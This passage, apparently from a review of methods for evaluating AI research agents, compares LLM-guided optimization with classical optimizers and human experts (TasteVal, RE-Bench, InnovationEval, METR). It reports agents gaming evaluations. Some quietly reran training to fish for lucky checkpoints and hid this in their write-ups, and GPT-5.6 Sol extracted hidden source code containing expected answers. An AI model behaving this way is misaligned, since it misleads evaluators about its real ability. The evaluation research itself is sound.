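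In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) ran Centaur on 296 mathematical functions with two or five inputs, telling the model only the function's bounds and past scores. Averaged over three language models, CMA-ES beat the model working alone on 135 of the functions, and Centaur beat the model alone on 149. They do not report comparing Centaur with CMA-ES directly, but these results suggest that little of the hybrid's advantage remains when the model has no relevant knowledge. That makes the control with hand-written rules more urgent.

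*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) also provides some evidence on when to use the language model. It compared several arrangements on a scale where higher is better. A fixed Gaussian process scored 0.451, and a language model that could only steer the Gaussian process scored 0.516. An agent in charge throughout scored 0.569, while an agent that ran the opening and then handed over to a numerical optimizer scored 0.570, so the language model was evidently unnecessary in the second half of the search. This fits the earlier results on budgets, in which the model's knowledge helped most while data were scarce.

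### Genes, molecules and proteins

One hybrid from laboratory science did include a control of this kind. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) found that a language-model agent did just as well when they shuffled the results it saw, so they designed a method that uses the model mainly for what it already knows. Each task is to find which of more than 18,000 genes have a strong effect on a cell when switched off. In each round, the language model names five promising genes, and a simple algorithm fills a batch of 128 with their nearest untested neighbours. The algorithm finds these neighbours using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar genes close together. The score is the number of hits after five rounds, where a hit is a gene whose effect exceeds a threshold.

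| Dataset | Random search | Gaussian process | Linear UCB | Hybrid, Claude Sonnet 4 | Hybrid, random centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 24 | 139 | 110 | 179 | 76 |
| IFNG | 26 | 24 | 98 | 95 | 54 |
| Carnevale | 35 | 20 | 51 | 68 | 45 |
| Sanchez | 32 | 25 | 75 | 64 | 37 |
| Sanchez Down | 35 | 33 | 87 | 47 | 29 |

Linear UCB is a classical method that fits a linear model to the embeddings and picks the candidates with the highest optimistic forecasts. The hybrid was competitive with it but not clearly better. It beat linear UCB on two datasets, roughly tied on one and lost on two. The same version of the hybrid also lost to linear UCB on two of three sets of molecules.

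The last column shows an evaluator how much the language model's choice of genes matters. When the five centres are picked at random and the nearest-neighbour step is kept, the number of hits falls by 35 to 58 percent. The knowledge doesn't have to come from a model that writes text. *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (Chaudhry, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings from large pretrained models to describe each candidate and a statistical optimizer to choose among them. This method beat language models that worked from a prompt on 61 biology and chemistry benchmarks.

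Whether a hybrid beats a language model alone also depends on the task. *When Do LLMs Improve Bayesian Optimization?*, a systematic comparison from 2025, tested reasoning models, fine-tuned models and tool-using agents against statistical methods. On molecules, reasoning models did badly on their own because they misread the long character strings that encode a structure and could not handle long lists of candidates. Agents that called chemistry software and a statistical model overcame both problems. They had an advantage mainly when all the starting molecules were alike. From random starting points, a good statistical rule was at least as effective.

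The order reversed on proteins, where the task was to choose four amino acids at a binding site, a choice that can be written in four letters. Reasoning models did well by forming hypotheses from biochemistry, while the agents relied too much on their tools. An extended version, *Bayesian Optimization for Biochemical Discovery with LLMs*, adds that withholding information from the models sometimes improved their results. Part of the improvement was luck, because models given no information about the target often started with the same amino acid in all four positions, which happens to work well in one of the proteins.

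### Crediting the model for a hybrid's score

A hybrid's win helps anyone who wants a well-tuned network, but it is little evidence of how capable the language model is. Adding Qwen 27B to CMA-ES improved the average score by 0.0022, about one standard error, while adding CMA-ES to Qwen 27B improved it by 0.0141. Anyone who saw only the hybrid's final score of 0.9763 might credit the model with an ability it lacks, since by itself it had barely moved from the starting configuration.

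The model's contribution is the difference in performance between the hybrid and the same hybrid with a stand-in for the model, such as random centres, fixed rules or random variations. This difference also depends on the classical optimizer, because one that already handles unordered choices well, as TPE does, would leave less for the model to improve. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) tests another division of labour, in which the model writes a program and CMA-ES tunes the numbers in it. It compares this combination with the model doing everything and with CMA-ES tuning a fixed program. On tasks where the program was itself an optimization algorithm, the combination did far better than the model alone.

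The language model's contribution is harder to separate from the optimizer's when the agent decides how to use the optimizer. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) puts the language model in charge of a Bayesian optimizer that it can query, overrule or reconfigure during the run. The paper reports substantially better results than Centaur. Without prior knowledge, its agent matches standard Bayesian optimization, and with hints in plain language it does better. The result without hints shows that the agent can leave the numerical work to the optimizer without worsening the results, and only the result with hints shows that the model improves the search. An evaluator who lets an agent install an optimization package should therefore also run that package alone, with the same budget and the same hints converted into ranges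 and starting values.

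## The case for human experts as the reference point

Comparing a research agent with TPE or independent sampling cannot show whether the agent could do a researcher's job. Laboratories have had good optimizers for years and still employ researchers, so an agent could beat every optimizer on every task without replacing any researchers.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether AI will replace researchers. According to a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers expect AI companies to automate their research fully, which could make progress much faster and leave people less able to understand or control the resulting systems. Others see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Several AI developers and governments want early warning of full automation so that they have time to tighten security, and for that purpose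 the most relevant comparison is with people.

Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *RE-Bench* that if agents do significantly worse than experts who have the same resources, they probably cannot automate the experts' work. But an agent that does better than experts on a set of tasks may still be unable to replace them, because the job may include things that the tasks leave out.

Another argument for human baselines is that benchmarks lose their meaning without them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that many benchmarks compare new models with older ones rather than with people. Their employer, Epoch AI, gave models some of its regular tasks, such as planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. The best models scored 65 percent on average.

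### The time limit in RE-Bench

In RE-Bench, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven machine-learning engineering tasks. The best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours.

The 32 hours are a total across separate attempts, of which only the best counts, so the result describes several people working independently rather than one person working for four days. The agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent, including programs from two models that beat all nine experts at speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip. Submitting many solutions in this way resembles independent sampling, and it works well when time is short.

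### How TasteVal separates judgment from coding

An agent that writes code quickly can do well on RE-Bench even if it chooses its experiments badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) presents a test that separates coding speed from the ability to choose experiments well. The paper defines "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its tasks fix the problem, so they measure only how well an agent designs and interprets experiments.

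The tested model reads the task and the data, then describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, implements the experiment, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The tested model cannot run experiments itself and never sees the code. The coding agent must not fill in missing details or suggest what to try next. Other language models enforce these rules by rejecting vague descriptions and any report that contains advice. The loop continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The tested model's own tokens do not count towards the 40 hours.

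Every submission gets a validation score and a test score, but the tested model receives only the validation score. The result of the run is the test score of the submission the model finally selects.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. The tasks cover text and images, and include choosing training data, training language models from scratch and making models resist adversarial prompts. The paper prints one similar task that they did not use. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to choose the 500 million that will train the best small model. All nine languages count equally, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would repeat every Zulu page more than four times, so the researcher has to decide how much repetition is worthwhile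 and how strictly to filter the rest.

For the human baseline, 24 experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, at least two on each task. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to review the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours first, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. The reference for each task is the best expert attempt, while a model's result is the average of six runs, so an average model run is compared with the best of about three people.

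### The compute multiplier

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach that score / chip hours the model needed to reach it.

Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours, and a model passes 1.0 after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, whether the model then stops improving or climbs to 1.5. If the model instead finishes with a score that the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

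The weaker run counts as having used all 40 hours even if its best result came earlier, which exaggerates the lead of whichever side is ahead. If the expert in the first example had reached 1.0 after 25 hours and then found nothing better, the multiplier would still be 2, although the model reached that score only 1.25 times as fast.

A model's overall multiplier is the geometric mean over its runs and then over the tasks, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 1 on another give an overall multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with people indirectly. They compare these models with the best runs of Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into human units using other models that they can compare with both references. If a model needs half the compute of the Opus 5.0 reference, and that reference is 1.25 times as efficient as the expert, the model's multiplier is 2 × 1.25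 = 2.5. The conversion ratios differ up to ninefold between tasks.

The table shows 9 of the models tested. The final score is scaled so that a deliberately weak baseline gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
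| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert per task | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven gives nearly the same multiplier, 2.25. The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks.

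The intervals would be even wider if they included uncertainty about the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the model runs but kept the reference attempts fixed. Human performance varied a lot, and with about three experts per task, replacing one of them could have noticeably changed the reference. The evidence that Opus 5.5 uses experimental compute more efficiently than these experts is therefore fairly good, but the factor of 2.3 is a rough estimate.

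Separating design from coding does not seem to have distorted the results. When Opus 4.8 did both, its multiplier was 0.80 instead of 0.84, a difference well within the noise.

### Why the multiplier accelerated and the scores did not

Since December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Before that, it doubled every 14 months. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no such acceleration.

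In the table, the multiplier grew by a factor of 8.2, or about three doublings, from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, a little over nine months. The final score grew by a factor of only 1.6 over the same period.

Flattening learning curves would explain the difference. Late in a run, a small lead in score amounts to a lead of many hours. If an expert's score rises by only 10 percent between hour 20 and hour 40, a model that stays 10 percent ahead throughout reaches the expert's final score at hour 20 and gets a multiplier of 2. Each doubling of the multiplier came with a rise in the final score of nearly 80 percent from o1 to GPT-5.2, but about 17 percent from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut all runs short, the multiplier's doubling time increased, which also fits this explanation.

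So part of the acceleration may come from models reaching the flat part of the curve. The saving would still be real for a laboratory that needs the last few percent and would otherwise need twice the compute to get them. But "doubling every three months" does not describe the quality of the results.

Forecasters use the multiplier because it is in units of compute. The AI Futures Model, which simulates how fast AI could automate its own development, takes as an input the rate at which research taste improves. Replacing one forecaster's estimate of that rate with the TasteVal trend moves the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that untested skills, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly. The extrapolation also depends on how much of the trend reflects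 research judgment rather than better tuning.

### What the multiplier cannot show without a search control

TasteVal doesn't show how the models compare with automated methods such as random search or Bayesian optimization, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared them only with the weak baseline, the experts and variants of their own setup. A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 needed less than half the expert's chip time. A Bayesian optimization method such as TPE might also have needed less than half, or it might never have reached the expert's score.

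If TPE, starting from the first working submission, got a multiplier of 0.2, Opus 5.5's result would depend on something that numerical search lacks, and "research taste" would be a reasonable name for it. If TPE got 1.5, much of the model's lead over the experts would be available from a free package that laboratories already use, and the forecast should not treat that part of the lead as new.

The paper's published language task shows what such a control would involve. Its training script has ten adjustable settings, which TPE could tune directly. To let TPE choose the data too, someone would have to express that choice in numbers, such as a share for each language and a cutoff for a quality filter. That would give a fixed space of about 20 settings, and designing it would already take some research judgment. Outsiders could run this control on the published task, but only Jaffe and Sherburn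 can run it on the eight secret ones.

A high multiplier doesn't come from the setup alone, since GPT-4 got 0.03 with the same chip and coding agent as the other models. More thinking also seems to help, as Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum, although the intervals overlap.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that tuning alone does not get far. Older models such as o1 mostly ran sweeps over the settings of their first valid submission, and they did badly. But their first submissions were probably poor, and a language model may choose sweep points less well than TPE would.

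A side experiment has a similar gap, since it included no statistical forecaster. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each experiment and the earlier results in the same run. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608, and noise in training and scoring sets a floor of at least 0.211. The models have closed about half the distance between the two. In the earlier tests by Rychert and colleagues, however, a random forest's forecasts were more accurate than a language model's. A statistical forecaster would need the experiments in numerical form, which embeddings of the descriptions could provide.

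### Research or metric optimization

A more basic objection is that tests like TasteVal and RE-Bench measure how well an agent improves a given number, which is only part of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, makes this point. It acknowledges that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, and calls such evaluations helpful but "limited to narrow, verifiable tasks".

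Jaffe and Sherburn largely agree. They write that progress on their benchmark seems to come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. They had a language model sort 540 of the models' selected submissions by novelty. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, "composed" ones combine published parts, "modified" ones change the structure of a part, and "invented" ones contain a part that does not exist in the literature. The language model labeled most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 as tuned, most from better runs as composed, and none as invented.

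But none of the experts' submissions was invented either. Of these, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified, so the lack of inventions doesn't show a difference between models and people. More likely, a task with a clear score, one chip and 40 hours rewards a good combination of known methods, whoever works on it. The labels also don't show how much of each score came from tuning, because composed methods have settings too. The tuning test that Pelleriti and colleagues used for program search could separate the effect of tuning from that of the method.

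One variant of TasteVal is closer to ordinary research. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation set and the scoring method, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The hidden-score multipliers also understate how the models compare with people, because the experts could see their scores.

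No classical optimizer could run in this variant, because it would have nothing to measure. The models built their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often assembled them from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly took them from its own training data, and its sets often predicted the test score poorly. This variant is one of the few parts of TasteVal that clearly tests an ability TPE lacks.

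The transcripts also show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, a weakness that a best score tends to obscure. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 still outscored the best experts on average, so rarely repeating experiments may not lower scores much on these tasks. Mistaking noise for an effect does more harm in research that others want to build on.

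*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a way to evaluate agents without an automatic score, called a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's output. The first two evaluations used papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different approach strictly. Still, the result suggests that the gap between agents and researchers is much wider when nobody supplies a metric.

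### A published method as the reference

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, keeps the metric but requires agents to invent a technique for training a language model further after its initial training, and to beat a strong existing method with it (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The reference was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

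Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of that gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times and excluding out-of-scope gains, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by reusing older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Any best score from many noisy trials is biased in this way, but here the agents' own notes show that they recognized the bias. An evaluator who relied on the write-ups would have credited both agents with a success.

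Knowing the answer did not fully solve the problem, so coming up with ideas was not the agents' only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, which probably had the SDPO paper in its training data, got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1, which probably had it too, tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when given the text of the paper.

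GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92 percent of the best expert's final score on TasteVal, but 15 percent of the human gain on InnovationEval. The two tests differ in their tasks, budgets and access to information. They also differ in their zero point, which is a deliberately weak baseline in TasteVal and a strong method in InnovationEval.

Human experts set the top of the scale, but the bottom needs to be chosen just as carefully. Suppose a weak baseline has an error of 4.0, a well-tuned standard recipe 3.2, and the best human result 3.0. An agent that only finds the standard recipe scores (4.0 − 3.2)/(4.0 − 3.0) = 80 percent if the scale starts at the weak baseline, and zero if it starts at the recipe. A tuned optimizer's score would be a good choice for the bottom, because any points above it would reflect gains that tuning could not provide.

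InnovationEval's own reference, SDPO, has the opposite weakness. It is a published success, while most human attempts to invent a training method fail and go unreported. A typical researcher with 3,000 chip hours might also have achieved 15 percent or less. The test shows that two agents did not match one good human idea, which is much harder than matching the average researcher. It also covers only one method, though Owen and Bye plan to repeat it with others.

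### What company evaluations compare with

When AI companies assess whether a model could automate their research, they tend to compare it with their own staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, concludes that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". It adds that the model speeds up Anthropic's research in line with current trends.

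On TasteVal, the same Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.72 relative to the best experts. The two findings are compatible, partly because the interval for that figure includes 1, but mainly because the human researchers in each comparison do different work. TasteVal's experts design experiments for a fixed metric with one chip, while Anthropic's comparison is with people doing the whole job, including deciding what to work on. A claim that a model has passed human researchers is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which part of their work it covers.

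METR (2026), an organization that evaluates models before release, asked whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The reference point here is the pace of a whole laboratory. Unlike a contest between an agent and an expert, this comparison accounts for classical optimizers, because the laboratory's researchers can already use them. A new model that only did what TPE does would barely speed them up. But acceleration is hard to measure, since nobody can observe the same laboratory in the same months without the model.

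METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon tasks, which use human working time as the reference. A model's result is how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in that setup, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such an exploit as a success credits the model with hours of human work that it did not do.

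METR's November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much these judgments can depend on a single optimization task. METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The main evidence for the improvement was information from Anthropic and a strong result on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) has also used the contest to measure human and AI work on a common dollar scale, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) puts the human cost at about $2,500 per one-percent speedup.

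These reference points are all people, earlier models or the pace of a laboratory, not a tuned optimizer. That makes sense for most research tasks, because an optimizer could not even start them. The speedrun is an exception, because speeding up a training script is close to the *autoresearch* task, on which TPE tied with the Opus 4.6 code editor. Contributors to the public contest have already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, so they may have left little for TPE to find. If TPE failed on METR's version too, the model's result would be more impressive.

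## Which budget to equalize, and how many runs to compare

An evaluator comparing TPE with a research agent has to decide which budget to equalize. TPE picks its next trial almost instantly, while an agent may write thousands of tokens first. That reasoning doesn't count against the agent if the budget is a number of trials, but it can use up much of the budget if the limit is elapsed time. The evaluator could also equalize chip time, tokens or money, and some published results change with the choice.

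### What the main studies count

Ferreira and colleagues gave every method 24 hours on *autoresearch*, not counting the time the language models took to write. A rewritten script could be up to 16,384 tokens long. If a model writes a 10,000-token answer at 50 tokens a second, the writing takes 200 seconds. That lengthens a five-minute trial to more than eight minutes and reduces the number of trials that fit in 24 hours of elapsed time from 288 to about 173. TPE and the Opus 4.6 code editor tied when only training time counted, but the code editor might well have lost if writing time had counted too.

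A limit on trials would have hurt other methods. SMAC averaged 431 trials because many of its trials crashed quickly, so a limit of 300 would have stopped it after roughly 17 of its 24 hours. Stopping then would hardly have mattered here, since Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement after trial 300.

Jaffe and Sherburn likewise leave the tested model's tokens out of TasteVal's budget, so the model can reason between experiments without using up any of the budget. In a variant of the test, they kept Opus 5.0 working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, and its total cost rose by 53 percent. The efficiency gain is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, but a high compute multiplier may partly reflect heavy spending on tokens.

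Each TasteVal run also has a single chip and runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means half the time on the same hardware, not the same time on half the hardware. Running experiments in sequence suits methods that learn from each result. If all the trials ran in parallel on 40 chips, random search would do just as well, but an agent that uses each result to design the next experiment would lose much of its advantage.

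Gideoni and colleagues chose a different budget for each field, based on what is usually scarce. For mathematical problems, the budget was $20 of model calls. ShinkaEvolve needed about ten hours to spend that, while the two sampling baselines needed one to three because many of their calls can run at once. A three-hour limit would have stopped ShinkaEvolve less than a third of the way through. For agent scaffolds, the budget was the number of candidates tested, since a test typically costs between $1 and $10. The counts were only roughly equal, at 50 for independent sampling, about 60 for ShinkaEvolve and up to 90 for ADAS, another automated method.

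A count of model answers leaves out the computing time used by the candidate programs. Beck and colleagues found that letting each program run for 20 seconds instead of 5 could improve results considerably. A longer limit allows more numerical search inside each program.

Most studies of program search measure the budget in proposals, the candidate programs that the model writes. Oved, Pony and colleagues compared three systems this way in *Evolution or Illusion?* (September 2026). In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026), they argued that proposals were the wrong unit and compared the same systems by tokens. The table lists both papers with the other main studies.

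| Study | Equal for both sides | Not counted | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | 24 hours of training time | Language model's writing time and tokens | 3, later 5 to 8 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 40 hours of chip time, 120 hours elapsed | Tested model's tokens, experts' pay | 6 per task |
| Gideoni and colleagues, mathematics | $20 of model calls | Programs' computing time, elapsed time | 1 for ShinkaEvolve |
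| Beck and colleagues | Number of model answers | Tokens per answer | 3 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Number of model answers | Tokens per answer | 5, baseline 30 or 100 |
| Oved and colleagues, September | Number of proposals | Tokens per proposal | 40 |
| Oved and colleagues, October | Tokens | Programs' computing time | 40 |
| METR, speedrun | Dollars for labour, tokens and chips | Chips used by people | 1 |

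Measuring the budget in answers rather than tokens probably did little harm in Beck's study, because hill sampling and repeated sampling both show the model one program to edit, so their prompts should be of similar length. In Gupta's study, the full OpenEvolve recipe probably used more tokens per answer than the baseline, because it adds further programs to the prompt. It still came last, so the evidence against it is somewhat stronger than it looks.

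### Money as a common unit

In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) recommends counting every cost, including running experiments as well as tokens or human time. An evaluator can add these up in dollars. The note also distinguishes the score reached with a fixed budget from the budget needed to reach a fixed score. The *autoresearch* comparison uses the first measure, and TasteVal's compute multiplier is a version of the second, with chip time as the budget.

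METR applied the dollar approach to the NanoGPT speedrun. Each of six models could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chips over five days, starting from a record set in March 2026. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs, so a comparison by tokens alone would have missed most of the spending. METR attributes that high share partly to its setup, which gave every agent constant access to 32 chips.

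METR then looked for the budget at which an agent and a human contributor would achieve the same speedup. It estimated that human labour costs $2,500 per percent of speedup, which put the break-even budget for Opus 4.8 at $3,300. Agents tend to do better than people below the break-even budget and worse above it. The break-even budget depends heavily on the cost of human labour. It would fall to $120 if people needed only $1,000 per percent, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

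METR left the contributors' own chip costs out of the human side, which favors the humans, but only slightly. One contributor spent about $3,000 on chips for 18 records, or roughly $170 each. The six records that METR asked about in interviews took an average of 24 hours of work, worth $3,600 at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

Dollar figures can also change for reasons unrelated to research ability. In preliminary experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn cut the tested model's costs about fivefold by reusing parts of earlier prompts, with no effect on its performance. On average, a TasteVal run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. At equal cost, the experts would have been compared with the best of 32 model runs instead of an average one.

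Tokens are a steadier unit than dollars as long as every method uses the same model. But a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model, and tokens can't be used to compare an agent with TPE, which uses none. The most useful budget for comparing an agent with a classical optimizer is probably the total cost of chips and model calls. If the evaluator also publishes the tokens, chip hours and elapsed time of every trial, readers can redo the comparison in another unit.

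### What a proposal costs in tokens

In their October paper, Oved and colleagues did this kind of recalculation for program search. They had logs of 600 runs, 40 for each combination of three systems and five tasks. The systems were OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. Every run used GPT-5 mini and lasted 200 iterations. The baseline was 8,000 independent samples per task.

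Each proposal from an evolutionary system used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. The prompt for a sample contains only the task description. An evolutionary system's prompt also includes the program to be edited and part of the system's archive, and both grow during the run. Retries and extra calls use more tokens.

OpenEvolve uses an average of 22,985 tokens per proposal, so a budget of 28 million tokens allows about 1,200 proposals, enough for six runs of 200 iterations. The same budget allows 5,600 independent samples at 5,000 tokens each. Equalizing the number of proposals instead of tokens would limit independent sampling to 1,200 samples.

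The systems also differ from each other in how many tokens they use per proposal. On the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, an AdaEvolve proposal used 1.9 times as many tokens as an OpenEvolve proposal. Giving both systems the same number of proposals on this problem would give AdaEvolve nearly twice the compute.

The table gives each system's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling, after the team removed scorer exploits. Ranges span the results of the three systems. The PRISM task is to schedule requests to language models, and the Cloudcast task is to send data cheaply between clouds.

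| Task | Cost of one proposal, in samples | Ratio at equal proposals | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal tokens, evolution led by 5 percent or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and by 23 to 28 percent on the other three, all on Heilbronn. The winner changed only for OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, where a 2 percent lead became a 1 percent deficit. The 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from 0.97 to 1.12, which includes 1, so the reversal could be due to chance.

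The table in Oved and colleagues' paper supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the advantage of evolution is often an accounting artifact. Once the exploits were removed, 11 of evolution's 15 leads over sampling were already 5 percent or less when both methods had the same number of proposals. Equalizing tokens instead brought one more lead down to that level and reduced the average lead from 8.5 to 6.9 percent. It gave sampling about six times as many attempts, but sampling gained little from them because it had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of samples added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6 percent on any task.

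Evolution, however, was still improving when the comparison ended. The pool of samples covered only budgets of 28 to 48 million tokens, so the team could use only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. Oved and colleagues therefore call their margins lower bounds, and evolution would probably lead by more with a larger budget.

Percentages can also mislead when good scores lie close together. The best circle packings total about 2.636, and published records differ by less than 0.01 percent. A 4 percent lead can therefore separate a near-record packing from a mediocre one that totals about 2.53.

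In two replications, the size of evolution's lead depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 1 to 7 percent on circle packing and 17 to 26 percent on Heilbronn, similar to the earlier results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by 53 to 59 percent on Cloudcast, where it had almost no lead with GPT-5 mini. Equalizing tokens barely changed the Gemini results, lowering the average ratio from 1.31 to 1.30.

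Equalizing model calls does not solve the problem either, because calls vary in length nearly as much as proposals do. When runs were compared at the same number of calls, the average lead with GPT-5 mini was 8.3 percent, almost the same as at the same number of proposals.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

A fixed number of proposals can still be divided among runs in different ways. A searcher with a budget of 800 could do one run of 800 iterations, or do 40 runs of 20 iterations and keep the best result. The 40 runs can happen in parallel, so the division also affects elapsed time.

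In the September paper, Oved and colleagues worked out the results of different divisions from 40 logged runs per system and task. Let M be the best score in a run after t iterations, and sort the n runs so that M₍₁₎ is the lowest and M₍ₙ₎ the highest. If someone picks k of the runs at random, the expected best score is

E[best of k] = Σ M₍ⱼ₎ · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed over j from k to n.

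C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the probability that the run ranked j is selected and is the best of the k, which requires the other k − 1 runs to come from the j − 1 runs below it. Suppose four runs score 1, 2, 3 and 10, for an average of 4. Of the six possible pairs, the best score is 10 in three, 3 in two and 2 in one, so the expected best of two is (30 + 6 + 2)/6 ≈ 6.3.

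The formula makes new runs unnecessary, but it assumes that a run told to stop after 20 iterations would behave like the first 20 iterations of a longer one. METR's note warns about the same assumption, since people and agents may plan differently for a day than for a week.

The ranking of the three systems on Cloudcast reversed when the number of runs changed. The scores below are multiplied by 1,000, and higher is better.

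| System | Expected score, one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

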